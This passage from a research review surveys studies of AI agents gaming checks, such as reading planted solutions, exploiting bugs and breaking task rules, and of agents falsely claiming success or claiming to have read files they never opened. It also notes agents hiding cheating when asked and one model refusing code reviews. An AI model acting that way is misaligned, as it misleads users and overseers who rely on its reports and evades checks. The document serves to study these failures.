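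Ma and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases where the check is leaky or measures the wrong thing. Here the tests were accurate, the agent couldn't read their code, and nobody had told it that passing them was the goal, so they call the behaviour "building to the test" instead. They leave open whether it reflects a lack of integrity or a failure to see the problem.

The evidence comes from one task, two agents and three runs per condition. Seven of the twelve runs with access to the tests bypassed some of the library, compared with none of the six runs without access. If access made no difference, there would be only about a 2.5% chance that all seven were runs with access.

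But that calculation assumes the problem could also have appeared in the other six runs. None of them delivered a demo page for the tests, so Ma and colleagues wrote one for each and designed it to call the library. (One page at first did some of the library's work, and fixing this lowered the run's score from 170 to 148.) Giving an agent the tests therefore also gave it a reason to build a demo page, which provided somewhere outside the library to implement the behaviour. The page didn't force the agent to bypass the library, since Claude built one in all six of its runs with the tests and used the library throughout in four. Still, the effect may be smaller on tasks where the tests run directly on what the user asked for.

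### How much an agent needs to see

Ma and colleagues' agents saw only the names of the tests, but an agent that can read the scoring program learns much more. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared two of its own task collections in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, cheated far more often on RE-Bench, where it could read the scoring code, than on HCAST, where it generally couldn't. This fits the rival hypothesis, but RE-Bench's tasks are also long research problems that reward ever higher scores, which gives an agent more reason to look for shortcuts.

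ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests on coding problems so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent can then pass only by disobeying the instructions, so every pass counts as cheating. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, partly because an agent that can't see a wrong test has little chance of matching it. Hiding tests therefore blocks this exploit, but agents without the tests may have been just as inclined to cheat.

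In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had teammates' work to copy, 33% cheated. So visible tests can lead agents to cheat without a bad example, although this figure alone doesn't show how many would have cheated if the tests had been hidden.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) asked models to summarise three articles, one of which was an empty file. The models could read the scoring script, which required three entries of 200 to 500 characters each but didn't check their content. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script, noticed this, and made up a summary for the empty file.

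The script would also have accepted a 200-character note saying that the file was empty, so inventing a summary did not help the agent pass. The script checked the format exactly but did not check whether the content was honest, just as the state check in the autosave task does not cover the final report.

Hiding the check from an agent prevents exploits that depend on the check's details. Others remain possible because an agent can often guess what a check will read, as the agent in the deleted-invoices case did. The three models that beat 22% of command-line checks also couldn't see the checking code.

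### The same models in different settings

The empty file is one of eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built. They count three as coding tasks: the empty file, plus easy and hard programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer. The other five have nothing to do with code:

- A sales agent can reach its quota only by recording a sale that breaks the rules.
- A customer service agent can send the link for rating its work to friendly customers and withhold it from angry ones.
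- An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it.
- A multiple-choice question comes with a hint that a particular wrong answer will score well.
- In another multiple-choice question, the option that earns a high reward is a harmful one.

Every model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Average rates were highest for the easy programming problems, the hint about the wrong answer and the sales quota, though the order varied by model. Two of these three aren't coding tasks, so gaming isn't limited to software. In all three, though, the agent knows exactly what will count as success. In the sales task, gaming the quota also meant misreporting. The one valid sale was worth about $30,000 and the agent needed $45,000, so it could reach the quota only by entering false information in the company's records.

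Training seems to increase gaming more on coding tasks than on other tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The overall rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding settings. All of these models had trained on mathematics and coding problems that a program could check. This supports the rival hypothesis, because gaming grew most in the domain where exact checks had supplied much of the reward. Some of the rise may reflect greater ability, though, since before training the models had trouble making progress on the empty-file task and so couldn't cheat on it.

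Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured gaming without relying on a judge to recognise it. They took 89 command-line tasks and added a folder containing each task's solution and tests, as if somebody had left it there by mistake. The operating system recorded any access to those files. Five agents attempted every task under five sets of instructions, and the table gives the share of runs in which they opened or changed the planted files:

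| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told there may be an information leak | Told to avoid solution and test files | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 12% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 17% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 16% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 25% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 60% | 52% | 7% | 16% |

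The first column probably overstates cheating. The folder had a note on what the files were for but no instruction to leave them alone, so an agent could reasonably have thought it was allowed to read them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 gamed the check by reading the tests, but it disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The second column is closer to everyday use, since a developer can forbid cheating in general but can't name a loophole that nobody has found yet. The rates are too low in another respect, because the system recorded only the planted shortcuts.

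Specific instructions helped four of the five models a great deal, but one GLM-5.2 run interpreted the ban on reading the folder's contents as still allowing it to run the programs inside.

Other tests of warnings gave mixed results. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tasks, the harshest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. The cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a warning lowered the cheating rate by only about 6 percentage points, from a starting rate above 50%.

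These rates also depend on how cheating is defined. *BAITBENCH* reports hacking in 82.5% of verdicts on one family of tasks, 72.5% on another and 16.3% on a third. In the third family, agents often read the answers to the test set and used them to choose between candidate models. Under the judges' instructions, this counted as hacking only if the submitted solution itself contained the leaked information. A stricter rule would have given a much higher rate for the same behaviour.

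Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on two older benchmarks. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, but none cheated on more than 2% of those in EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking in coding. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated the least on ImpossibleBench.

An earlier study with the same lead author, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), found similar differences in simple games. It planted four kinds of shortcut and tested twelve models. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited a bug in the game's code in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of runs but tampered with them in about 6%.

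That study also varied the difficulty of the games but kept the rules for winning equally exact. The harder versions of a word-guessing game, for example, allowed fewer guesses. Most models cheated more as the games got harder, and the later study found the same on command-line tasks. Each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs, but the increase was fairly consistent. Difficulty can therefore raise the rate of gaming even when verifiability doesn't change, so a comparison of two domains has to account for differences in difficulty.

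### Different models on the same tasks

Cheating rates differ most when many models face identical tasks. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

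Models from a single company can differ almost as much, so the company is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan's broad definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how closely the scenarios resemble ordinary work.

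The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a narrower spread in July 2026. It gave five models cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find a flag without breaking the rules, for example by attacking systems outside the task. The Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives the share of runs in which each model tried to cheat:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
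|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, so chance could move it by about three percentage points either way. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but neighbouring models may be in the wrong order.

In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. The code did no damage. The case resembles the harder games, where models cheated more when they had less chance of winning legitimately.

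*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when the institute asked them. Reading their written reasoning didn't expose every case either. Greenblatt had better results with Claude, which usually admitted to unfinished work when asked. The two kinds of question may differ, because admitting to a broken rule discredits work that has already passed, while admitting to a missing feature leads to more work. The institute's results also show a limit of exact checks, which can confirm that an agent found the flag but leave the user with only the agent's word for how it did so.

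### What the spread means for explanations based on domain

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in several of these studies, which makes it possible to follow one model through tasks that a program can check:

| Test | What counts as cheating | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| EvilGenie | Exploiting the checks on coding tasks | At most 2% |
| UK institute's cybersecurity tasks | Breaking the rules to find the flag | 12.6% |
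| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, general warning | Opening planted solutions or tests | 16% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, no warning | Opening planted solutions or tests | 34% |
| ImpossibleBench | Passing a test that contradicts the instructions | At least 78% |

All five rows come from well-instrumented domains, but their cheating rates differ. The rates depend heavily on which shortcut is available, whether the agent was warned and what the researchers count as cheating. They also depend on the model. In Gray Swan's results, the rates of two models differ by a factor of almost eighty on the same scenarios.

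Domain could still have an effect, since each model might cheat more where checks are exact. The large rise in cheating in coding settings after reinforcement learning suggests that many do. A difference between models may also be a delayed effect of verifiers, if one developer repaired its flawed training checks and another didn't. The UK institute thinks cheating depends largely on training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on a model's capability.

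The low rates at the top of Gray Swan's table count against the strongest version of the rival hypothesis, that an agent will optimize for any exact check it can see. They also make comparisons between domains less reliable, because the conclusion can depend on the benchmark. A researcher who measured cheating in code with EvilGenie would conclude that good instrumentation keeps agents honest, while one who tested the same model with ImpossibleBench would conclude the opposite.

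## How often agents falsely claim success in different domains

Cheating rates measure what agents do to pass a check, but not what they tell the user after they fail. The most direct measure of false success claims is the share of failed runs that an agent reports as successes. An agent that fails ten tasks and claims to have completed four of them scores 40%, regardless of how many other tasks it got right.

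Four sources report this share or give enough data to calculate it. Advani measured it in simulated customer service and in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, shopping and music. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) recorded it for two agents on OSWorld's desktop tasks. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested ParaGUI, a system that divides one task among several GUI agents. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that control a robot by writing code.

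| Work | Agents | Failed runs | Reported as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom support (Advani) | Eight model families | 442 | 3% |
| Robot manipulation (*CodeActionBench*) | Three agents | 99 | 27% |
| Airline support (Advani) | Eight model families | 393 | 45% |
| Retail support (Advani) | Eight model families | 895 | 47% |
| Desktop tasks (Kumar and colleagues) | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 248 | 48% |
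| Personal apps (Advani) | Four older model families | 1,879 | 76% |
| GUI tasks (*Beyond Sequential Interaction*) | ParaGUI | 125 | 89% |
| Desktop tasks (Kumar and colleagues) | System using qwen3.7-plus | 71 | 90% |

The two highest rates come from graphical interfaces, as the main hypothesis predicts. But the rate for AppWorld, where programs check the result exactly, is nearly as high, and the rate for robots operating in a physical scene is near the lowest. The same desktop tasks produced rates of both 48% and 90%. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers counted.

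### What counted as a failure and as a claim

For customer service, Advani used public runs from the tau2-bench benchmark. A simulated customer asks for something, such as a refund, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. If they differ, the run is a failure. Advani then searched the agent's closing message for set phrases. Wording such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. These made up 17% of failures in airline tasks, 24% in retail and 18% in telecom. A human check of 200 unambiguous messages matched the phrase search 91.5% of the time.

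AppWorld agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so their claims can be identified without a phrase search. Tests of the apps' final state then show whether the agent was right. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished, and also left out runs that stopped without writing anything. In the remaining 1,879 failures, agents falsely claimed success 1,425 times (76%) and honestly reported failure 454 times. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, so the 76% describes older models.

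Kumar and colleagues used OSWorld's checking scripts and counted any score below 0.99 as a failure, so partly correct work failed too. They treated a call to the command "done" as a claim of success. In their main system, one copy of the model qwen3.7-plus judged whether the task was possible, another planned it, and a third carried it out. Of the system's 71 failures, 64 ended with "done", six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped one. The agent never used its "fail" command, and in 61 of the 64 false claims it mentioned no obstacle.

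However, the agent's instructions discouraged it from admitting failure. It was supposed to report "fail" only for unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection, and not to question the earlier verdict that the task was possible. That verdict was wrong on seven tasks. In four of these, the agent worked out that the task was impossible but deferred to the verdict. In one failed run, it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then called "done".

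Without the seven impossible tasks, the share would still be 89% (57 of 64). But the restriction on "fail" applied to every task, so the figure reflects both the model and its instructions. The agent could also run commands and read files, so these weren't purely graphical tasks.

In *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, ParaGUI reported success in 111 of the 125 runs that a rule-based check of the final state marked as failures. In the other 14, it gave up or ran out of budget. About half of the false successes began with a single agent's mistake in the interface, and another 30% arose when the planner divided the task or combined the results. When several agents share a task, the part of the system that writes the report may never have seen the step that went wrong.

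The robot agents had to finish with a report and a separate true-or-false field stating whether they had succeeded. They could use camera images, contact sensors and the robot's own state, but never saw the checking program's result. They falsely claimed success in 3 of 20 failures, 13 of 38 and 11 of 41. Having to answer yes or no may have made it easier to admit failure than in Kumar and colleagues' system, which treated failure as an emergency.

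### Why the table does not rank domains

The choice of denominator explains much of AppWorld's high figure. The two agent designs that Advani kept had another 1,042 runs that stopped without a status. If these count as failures without a claim, the share of false successes drops from 76% to 49%, close to the shares for airline and retail. Leaving out the ambiguous customer service runs raises the share to 54% for airline and 63% for retail. For the robots, leaving out failures with no explicit claim raises it from 27% to 40%.

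An agent that doesn't claim success hasn't necessarily admitted failure, because it may have run out of steps. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, looks more honest than the larger system on the same desktop tasks, but 147 of its 361 runs reached the 100-step limit. It claimed success 214 times, which matches the number of remaining runs. Kumar and colleagues also report 142 admissions of failure, which therefore can't be a separate group of runs. They were probably mostly runs that hit the limit. If so, the small agent rarely chose to report failure and often ran out of steps instead.

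*Done, But Not Sure* found that agents in simulated physical spaces can also succeed without reporting it. The model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report success in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. An evaluator who treated a missing report as an admission of failure would also misread these runs.

A user usually wants to know something else: when the agent claims success, how likely is that to be true? This is claim precision, and it depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability s, claims every success, and also claims a share f of its failures. Its claim precision is then

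s / (s + (1 − s)f)

If an agent claims success on 90% of its failures (f = 0.9), its claim precision is 82% when it succeeds 80% of the time, but 32% when it succeeds 30%. So the same reporting habit can produce fairly reliable claims or mostly false ones, depending on the agent's success rate. In Kumar and colleagues' results, the larger system claimed success on a higher share of its failures than the small agent, yet 81% of its claims were true, compared with 45% of the small agent's.

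Evaluator errors can also make an agent's true claims of success look false. When Cui and colleagues audited OSWorld, they found that its scripts rejected about 14% of one agent's correct work. If the scripts rejected the same share of qwen3.7-plus's correct work, more than half of its 71 recorded failures would be real successes, and its claims about them would be true. This estimate is rough because it applies one agent's error rate to another. Kumar and colleagues found only one task on which the evaluator crashed, but counting crashes would miss a script that runs normally and rejects correct answers.

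The rate of false success claims varies more between models than between most of the domains. In the customer service tasks, the share of failures that the agent reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasoned at length before its false claims, but Advani found that it used this reasoning to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

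The effect of task difficulty depends on the measure. In AppWorld, agents claimed success in 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. In Kumar and colleagues' desktop runs, 88% of success claims made within ten steps were true, compared with 41% of those made after fifty. These results are compatible because long tasks fail more often, which makes success claims about them less reliable even if the agent is no more likely to claim success after a failure.

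In AppWorld, where the type of oracle stays the same, false success made up 94.5% of failures on Spotify tasks and 65.2% on Amazon tasks. Advani attributes the difference to what the tasks involve. An Amazon task requires a definite action, such as placing an order, so a failure is harder to hide. Spotify tasks involve more reading, so the agent can give a plausible account even if it changed nothing.

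### Who could see the failure

AppWorld's evaluator uses tests that check exactly what changed. The agents could read data from the apps but couldn't run those tests or see their results, so a high rate of false success claims there doesn't show that agents ignore exact checks.

In telecom, the simulated customer can check whether the problem is gone. If the agent says it has fixed a phone and the customer replies that it still doesn't work, the agent can try something else or hand the case to a person. Advani looked only at closing messages, and so would have missed any false claim that an agent made earlier and then withdrew. The low rate could therefore come from customers correcting agents rather than from agents being less inclined to make false claims.

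The phrase search could also explain the gap. Many of its phrases concern refunds, bookings and returns, so it might have missed claims about phones. But even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the telecom rate would be only about 21%, less than half the airline rate. The gap is therefore probably real, unless the search mislabelled many messages as honest. Its cause is less certain, because telecom is the only domain in which the user can check, and it had just 15 false successes.

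The table also leaves out the work that matters most to the main hypothesis, such as strategy memos and open-ended research projects. Researchers can count a false claim only if they have some way to decide that the task failed, so every row comes from tasks that a program could check.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the organisation's Frontier Risk Report, a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Where progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting a program or finding security flaws, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on work that required strategic judgment. On hard tasks, they routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to have finished it.

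This fits the hypothesis that weak checks lead agents to oversell their work. But METR links the deception to hard tasks, and a hard task can be easy to check. Its evidence included incidents from company reports, private disclosures and its own tests. Such incidents can show that agents deceive, but not how often. Company staff may also notice false claims more easily where checks are good, so the incidents could understate how common false claims are in the domains where checking is hardest.

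### Stopping before the change is saved

A graphical interface gives an agent many chances to stop one step too early. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that had to add three labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity and export them to a text file. It created the labels at the right times, opened an export dialog and declared the task done, but the file didn't exist.

*Are We There Yet?* (2026), which tested whether agents could operate desktop applications for blind users, found the same kind of mistake in Microsoft Word. An agent asked to save a document as a PDF found the export option and chose PDF, but never clicked the final Save button. A sighted user might notice that the dialog was still open, but a blind user is likely to depend more on what the agent reports.

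Zhou and colleagues inspected 80 failed runs from their best screen agent and 80 from their best command-line agent. In about 61% of the screen failures, the agent carried out a sequence of steps incorrectly, such as by skipping a confirmation. In the rest, it had trouble finding the right control. If an agent also failed to check the result, the researchers counted that under whichever of these problems occurred with it, so the study doesn't show how often the agents made false claims.

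Of the command-line failures, 94% came from commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. These failures are often obvious. In one task, a command for the design program FreeCAD crashed on the file it was meant to edit. The agent found no other suitable command and reported the task as infeasible, as instructed. But command-line work can also fail silently. Another agent couldn't find the command for Audacity's default sample format, so it used a different setting with a plausible name, and the default sample format never changed.

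The interface may therefore affect honesty by changing how visible failures are. An agent that reports a crash but misses an unsaved file may be equally willing to admit both. Better directions aren't enough to prevent failures like the unsaved file. When Zhou and colleagues spelled out the steps for 176 screen tasks, including when to save, the pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%.

An agent can also look at the right evidence and still give a false report. An agent running on Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, had to log in to a practice website. After it entered the username and password and clicked Login, the page showed a Logout link. The agent correctly noted that this meant the login had worked, but then clicked the Logout link.

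This logged the agent out, and the Login link came back. The agent read the new page correctly but reported that the Login link indicated a successful login, when it indicated the opposite. A program that only checked for the Logout link would have caught the mistake, but the agent never saw the result of that check.

### The same models with page text or screenshots

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. The researchers built 519 tasks on seven websites and ran each twice, once normally and once with a planted difficulty such as a slow page, a decoy record or a false success message. A program scored each run from the website's stored data. Six agents read the page as text. Three of the same models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also attempted the tasks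 from screenshots alone.

With the planted difficulties, 75% of the text agents' failures ended with the agent declaring the run finished when a required change was missing. In 57% of the screenshot agents' failures, the agent never declared the run finished, often because it kept repeating an action without making progress. At most 43% of the screenshot agents' failures could therefore have ended in the same kind of false declaration.

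The screenshot agents were much weaker, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the idea that a better view of the page leads to more honest endings. On the unmodified websites, their pass rates were 21 to 51 percentage points lower than those of the text agents using the same models. As with UI-TARS on the desktop, an agent that gets stuck doesn't reach the point where it could make a false claim. The two groups also ran in different software. Declaring a run finished isn't quite the same as claiming success either, because an agent could finish and report that something went wrong.

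The runs with planted success messages are more informative. In these runs, the website responded as if it had saved a change, but its server kept the old data, which an agent could discover by reading the data again. The text agents failed 70% of these 504 runs, with failure rates from 62% to 94% depending on the model. A false success message can thus mislead agents even where programs can read the page easily, much as the 5 in the autosave box could mislead an agent on the desktop.

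Difficulties that mainly required checking one's work lowered the text agents' pass rates by 25 to 39 points, and people's by 10 points on a smaller set of tasks. Both had access to the evidence, so the agents' larger drop suggests that they looked for it less often or used it less.

### Requiring a measurement before a claim

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested what happens when agents have to look at their work. Four models wrote code to design mechanical parts, such as a plate with holes in specified positions. A program measured each part exactly and compared it with the specification. Each model attempted each of the 13 tasks three times, giving 156 attempts per condition.

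They counted a silent failure when the code produced a valid part, the agent claimed to have finished, and the part failed at least one check. The numbers of failures below follow from the published success rates:

| Condition | Failed attempts | Silent failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 56 | 22 | 39% |
| Agent must see measurements before claiming | 35 | 5 | 14% |
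| Separate planner, coder and checker | 60 | 4 | 7% |

The measurements included details such as a hole's radius and position, but not the required values or a pass/fail result. The agent still had to compare the measurements with the specification, and once it had, it rarely claimed that a wrong part was right. This is what one would expect if many false claims are mistakes the agent misses because it hasn't checked.

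Rodrigues and colleagues then tested whether the measurements helped when agents didn't have to read them. In another 156 attempts, the agents got the same feedback, but a run could end as soon as the agent claimed completion, even if it had just changed the code and hadn't seen the new measurements. There were 14 silent failures, compared with 22 without any measurements and 5 when agents had to see the new measurements before finishing. Claim precision was 64% without measurements, 68% when they were available, and 96% when agents had to see them.

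The rule accounts for nearly all of the improvement in claim precision and about half of the reduction in silent failures. Both results suggest that giving an agent an oracle may achieve little if the agent can finish without using it. However, the software rejected claims made too early, so the rule would have prevented some false claims even if the agents had been just as inclined to make them.

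The rate of false claims also depends on what counts as one and whether the rate is calculated over all attempts or only failures. In the single-attempt condition, silent failures made up 14% of the 156 attempts and 39% of failures. But agents claimed completion on 98% of attempts, including those where the code didn't produce a valid part. If those claims count, nearly every failure came with a false claim.

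The study also shows how a weak evaluator can hide false claims. Partway through, Rodrigues and colleagues found that some of their checks were too lenient. Stricter checks changed 18 of 519 verdicts from pass to fail and none from fail to pass, exposing 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set of runs. If evaluators check less thoroughly in poorly instrumented domains, they will miss more false claims there, and the measured rates could look similar across domains even if the true rates differ.

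Strict checks can also be wrong. A mechanical engineer who examined the parts without seeing the program's verdicts disagreed with 14 of the 81. Ten of the disagreements were about one bracket, whose written specification could reasonably be read two ways. If an agent had chosen the reading the program didn't use, the program would have counted its honest claim as false.

### The missing experiment

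None of these studies varies both the interface and the agent's access to an oracle while counting false reports. The missing experiment would keep the task and the model the same, vary the interface, and cross that with whether the agent sees an oracle's verdict. For the autosave task, the four conditions would be:

| Access | Oracle withheld | Oracle shown |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface | The agent uses the menus and reports what it believes happened | The agent does the same, then sees whether the saved setting passed before it reports |
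| Programmatic | The agent uses commands and reports what it believes happened | The agent does the same, then sees whether the saved setting passed before it reports |

The same script would score all four conditions, and the agent would have the same step limit and the same clear option to report that it had failed or wasn't sure. With programmatic access, the agent could read the settings file even when the researchers withheld the verdict. The researchers should allow this, because it is the advantage a well-instrumented domain gives an agent, and record how often the agent does it.

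An agent that sees a failed check while it can still act may fix the mistake, which leaves fewer and harder failures. Suppose an agent that can't see check results fails 50 of 100 runs and claims success on 25 of those 50. If it could see the results, it might repair 40 of the failures and falsely claim success on 5 of the remaining 10. It would claim success on 50% of its failures in both cases, but users would receive 25 false reports in the first case and 5 in the second.

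Researchers could avoid this by copying each run when the agent stops working, showing the verdict to only one copy, and preventing both from making further changes. Both copies would then report on the same work. In a separate set of runs, researchers could let the agent continue after a failed check to see whether it fixes the work or games the script. Detecting gaming would require another, broader check that the agent never sees.

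If an agent still falsely claims success after seeing a failed check, that would point to a trained habit rather than an error. Comparing the interfaces adds a second test. If errors are the main cause, false claims should be more common with the graphical interface, but only when the agent doesn't see the verdict. If the gap between interfaces stays the same when the agent sees the verdict, the gap probably comes from something other than how easily the agent can check its work.

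Zhou and colleagues' benchmark would be a good starting point because its tasks are matched. At GPT-5.4's published pass rates, one run per task would give about 180 screen failures and 333 command-line failures. Detecting a difference between false-claim shares of 45% and 30% requires roughly 160 failures in each group by the usual statistical standards. Researchers would first need to repair the missing commands. Otherwise, most command-line failures would be obvious, and an agent could look more honest there only because its failures were harder to miss.

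Even this experiment would test only how access to an oracle affects an agent that has already been trained. To learn whether weak checks during training had led a model to oversell its results, researchers would have to run the experiment on two copies of the model, one trained with a lenient judge and the other with a strict one.

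## What agents misreport when tests exist

Programs can check more in coding than in almost any other domain, but a coding agent's final report usually includes claims that no test covers. Suppose an agent repairs a billing program and reports, "I read every file in the billing folder and found that a rounding error caused the crash. I fixed it, all 40 tests pass, and the change is ready to merge." The user can confirm the claim about the tests by running them. The other claims need other oracles:

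| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| All 40 tests pass | Running the tests |
| The agent read every file | The log of the agent's actions |
| A rounding error caused the crash | An experiment that removes only the rounding error |
| The change is ready to merge | The judgment of the project's maintainers |

Verifiability therefore depends on the claim as well as the domain. Passing tests are weak evidence even for the last claim, though it sounds close to what tests measure. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares maintainers' decisions with the automatic grader of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The share of agents' changes that maintainers would have merged was about 24 percentage points lower than the share the grader passed. That gap is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of a set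 of human-written changes that projects had in fact merged.

If weak checks lead to misreporting, then even in coding, false claims should be common where tests can't reach.

### Claiming to have read every file

OverclaimBench, the set of file-review tasks built by Smyth and colleagues, tests the second claim in the table. Each agent had to review a folder and write a one-page brief. Three of the five scenarios involved code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files) and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). The other two involved documents: 240 mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog of 519 documents.

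The tasks were feasible, since every folder fit within the context window of each of the eight proprietary models. The instructions also asked the agent to explain the scope of its review, so it had an obvious place to mention anything it had skipped.

A program then searched the agent's log for text from each file. It counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line unique to that file, so an agent could get full credit for skimming. If any file remained unopened, an LLM judge read the report and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed a full review. The judge assessed each of these reports eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them.

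Eleven models did each review 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews and did only the other two, for a total of 1,140 runs. Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of them (67.9%). In 622 of those 774 (80.4%), the report was misleading:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a full review | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
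| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
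| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |

In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and told the user that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6 Terra misled its user without saying anything false. It reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent what is in it. Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called the unread ones the main gap in its findings.

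Which models mislead users more often depends on whether omissions count. The Redwood Research essay suggests that overselling is less of a problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, than with Anthropic's models. Consistent with this, the three GPT models falsely claimed a full review in 48% of their incomplete runs, compared with 65% for the three Claude models. But if omissions count too, the GPT models misled the user in 94% of incomplete runs and the Claude models in 73%.

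Differences in software can't explain all of the variation. The Claude models and the four open models (the last four in the table) all ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and their rates still ranged from 59% to 85%.

### Code compared with documents

Agents falsely claimed full reviews in all five scenarios, including the three about code. In the release check, for example, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 modules but wrote that it had read all of them and that this was "not a sample".

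The totals pool the five scenarios, and Smyth and colleagues report that the rates varied strongly between them. Agents read the smallest share of the text in the two document scenarios, but these also had the most text, which may explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reviewed only documents, misled the user in 85% of its incomplete runs. The other eleven models, which reviewed both code and documents, did so in 80% of theirs. This doesn't show that documents make agents less honest, because it compares one model with eleven others.

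There is also little reason to expect a large difference. Running a program's tests doesn't show whether an agent read its source files, just as checking a proof doesn't show whether an agent read it. The log would show this in both cases, but the user is unlikely to look at it. An agent's claim to have read a folder of code is therefore no easier to check than a claim to have read a folder of documents.

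### What the unread files contained

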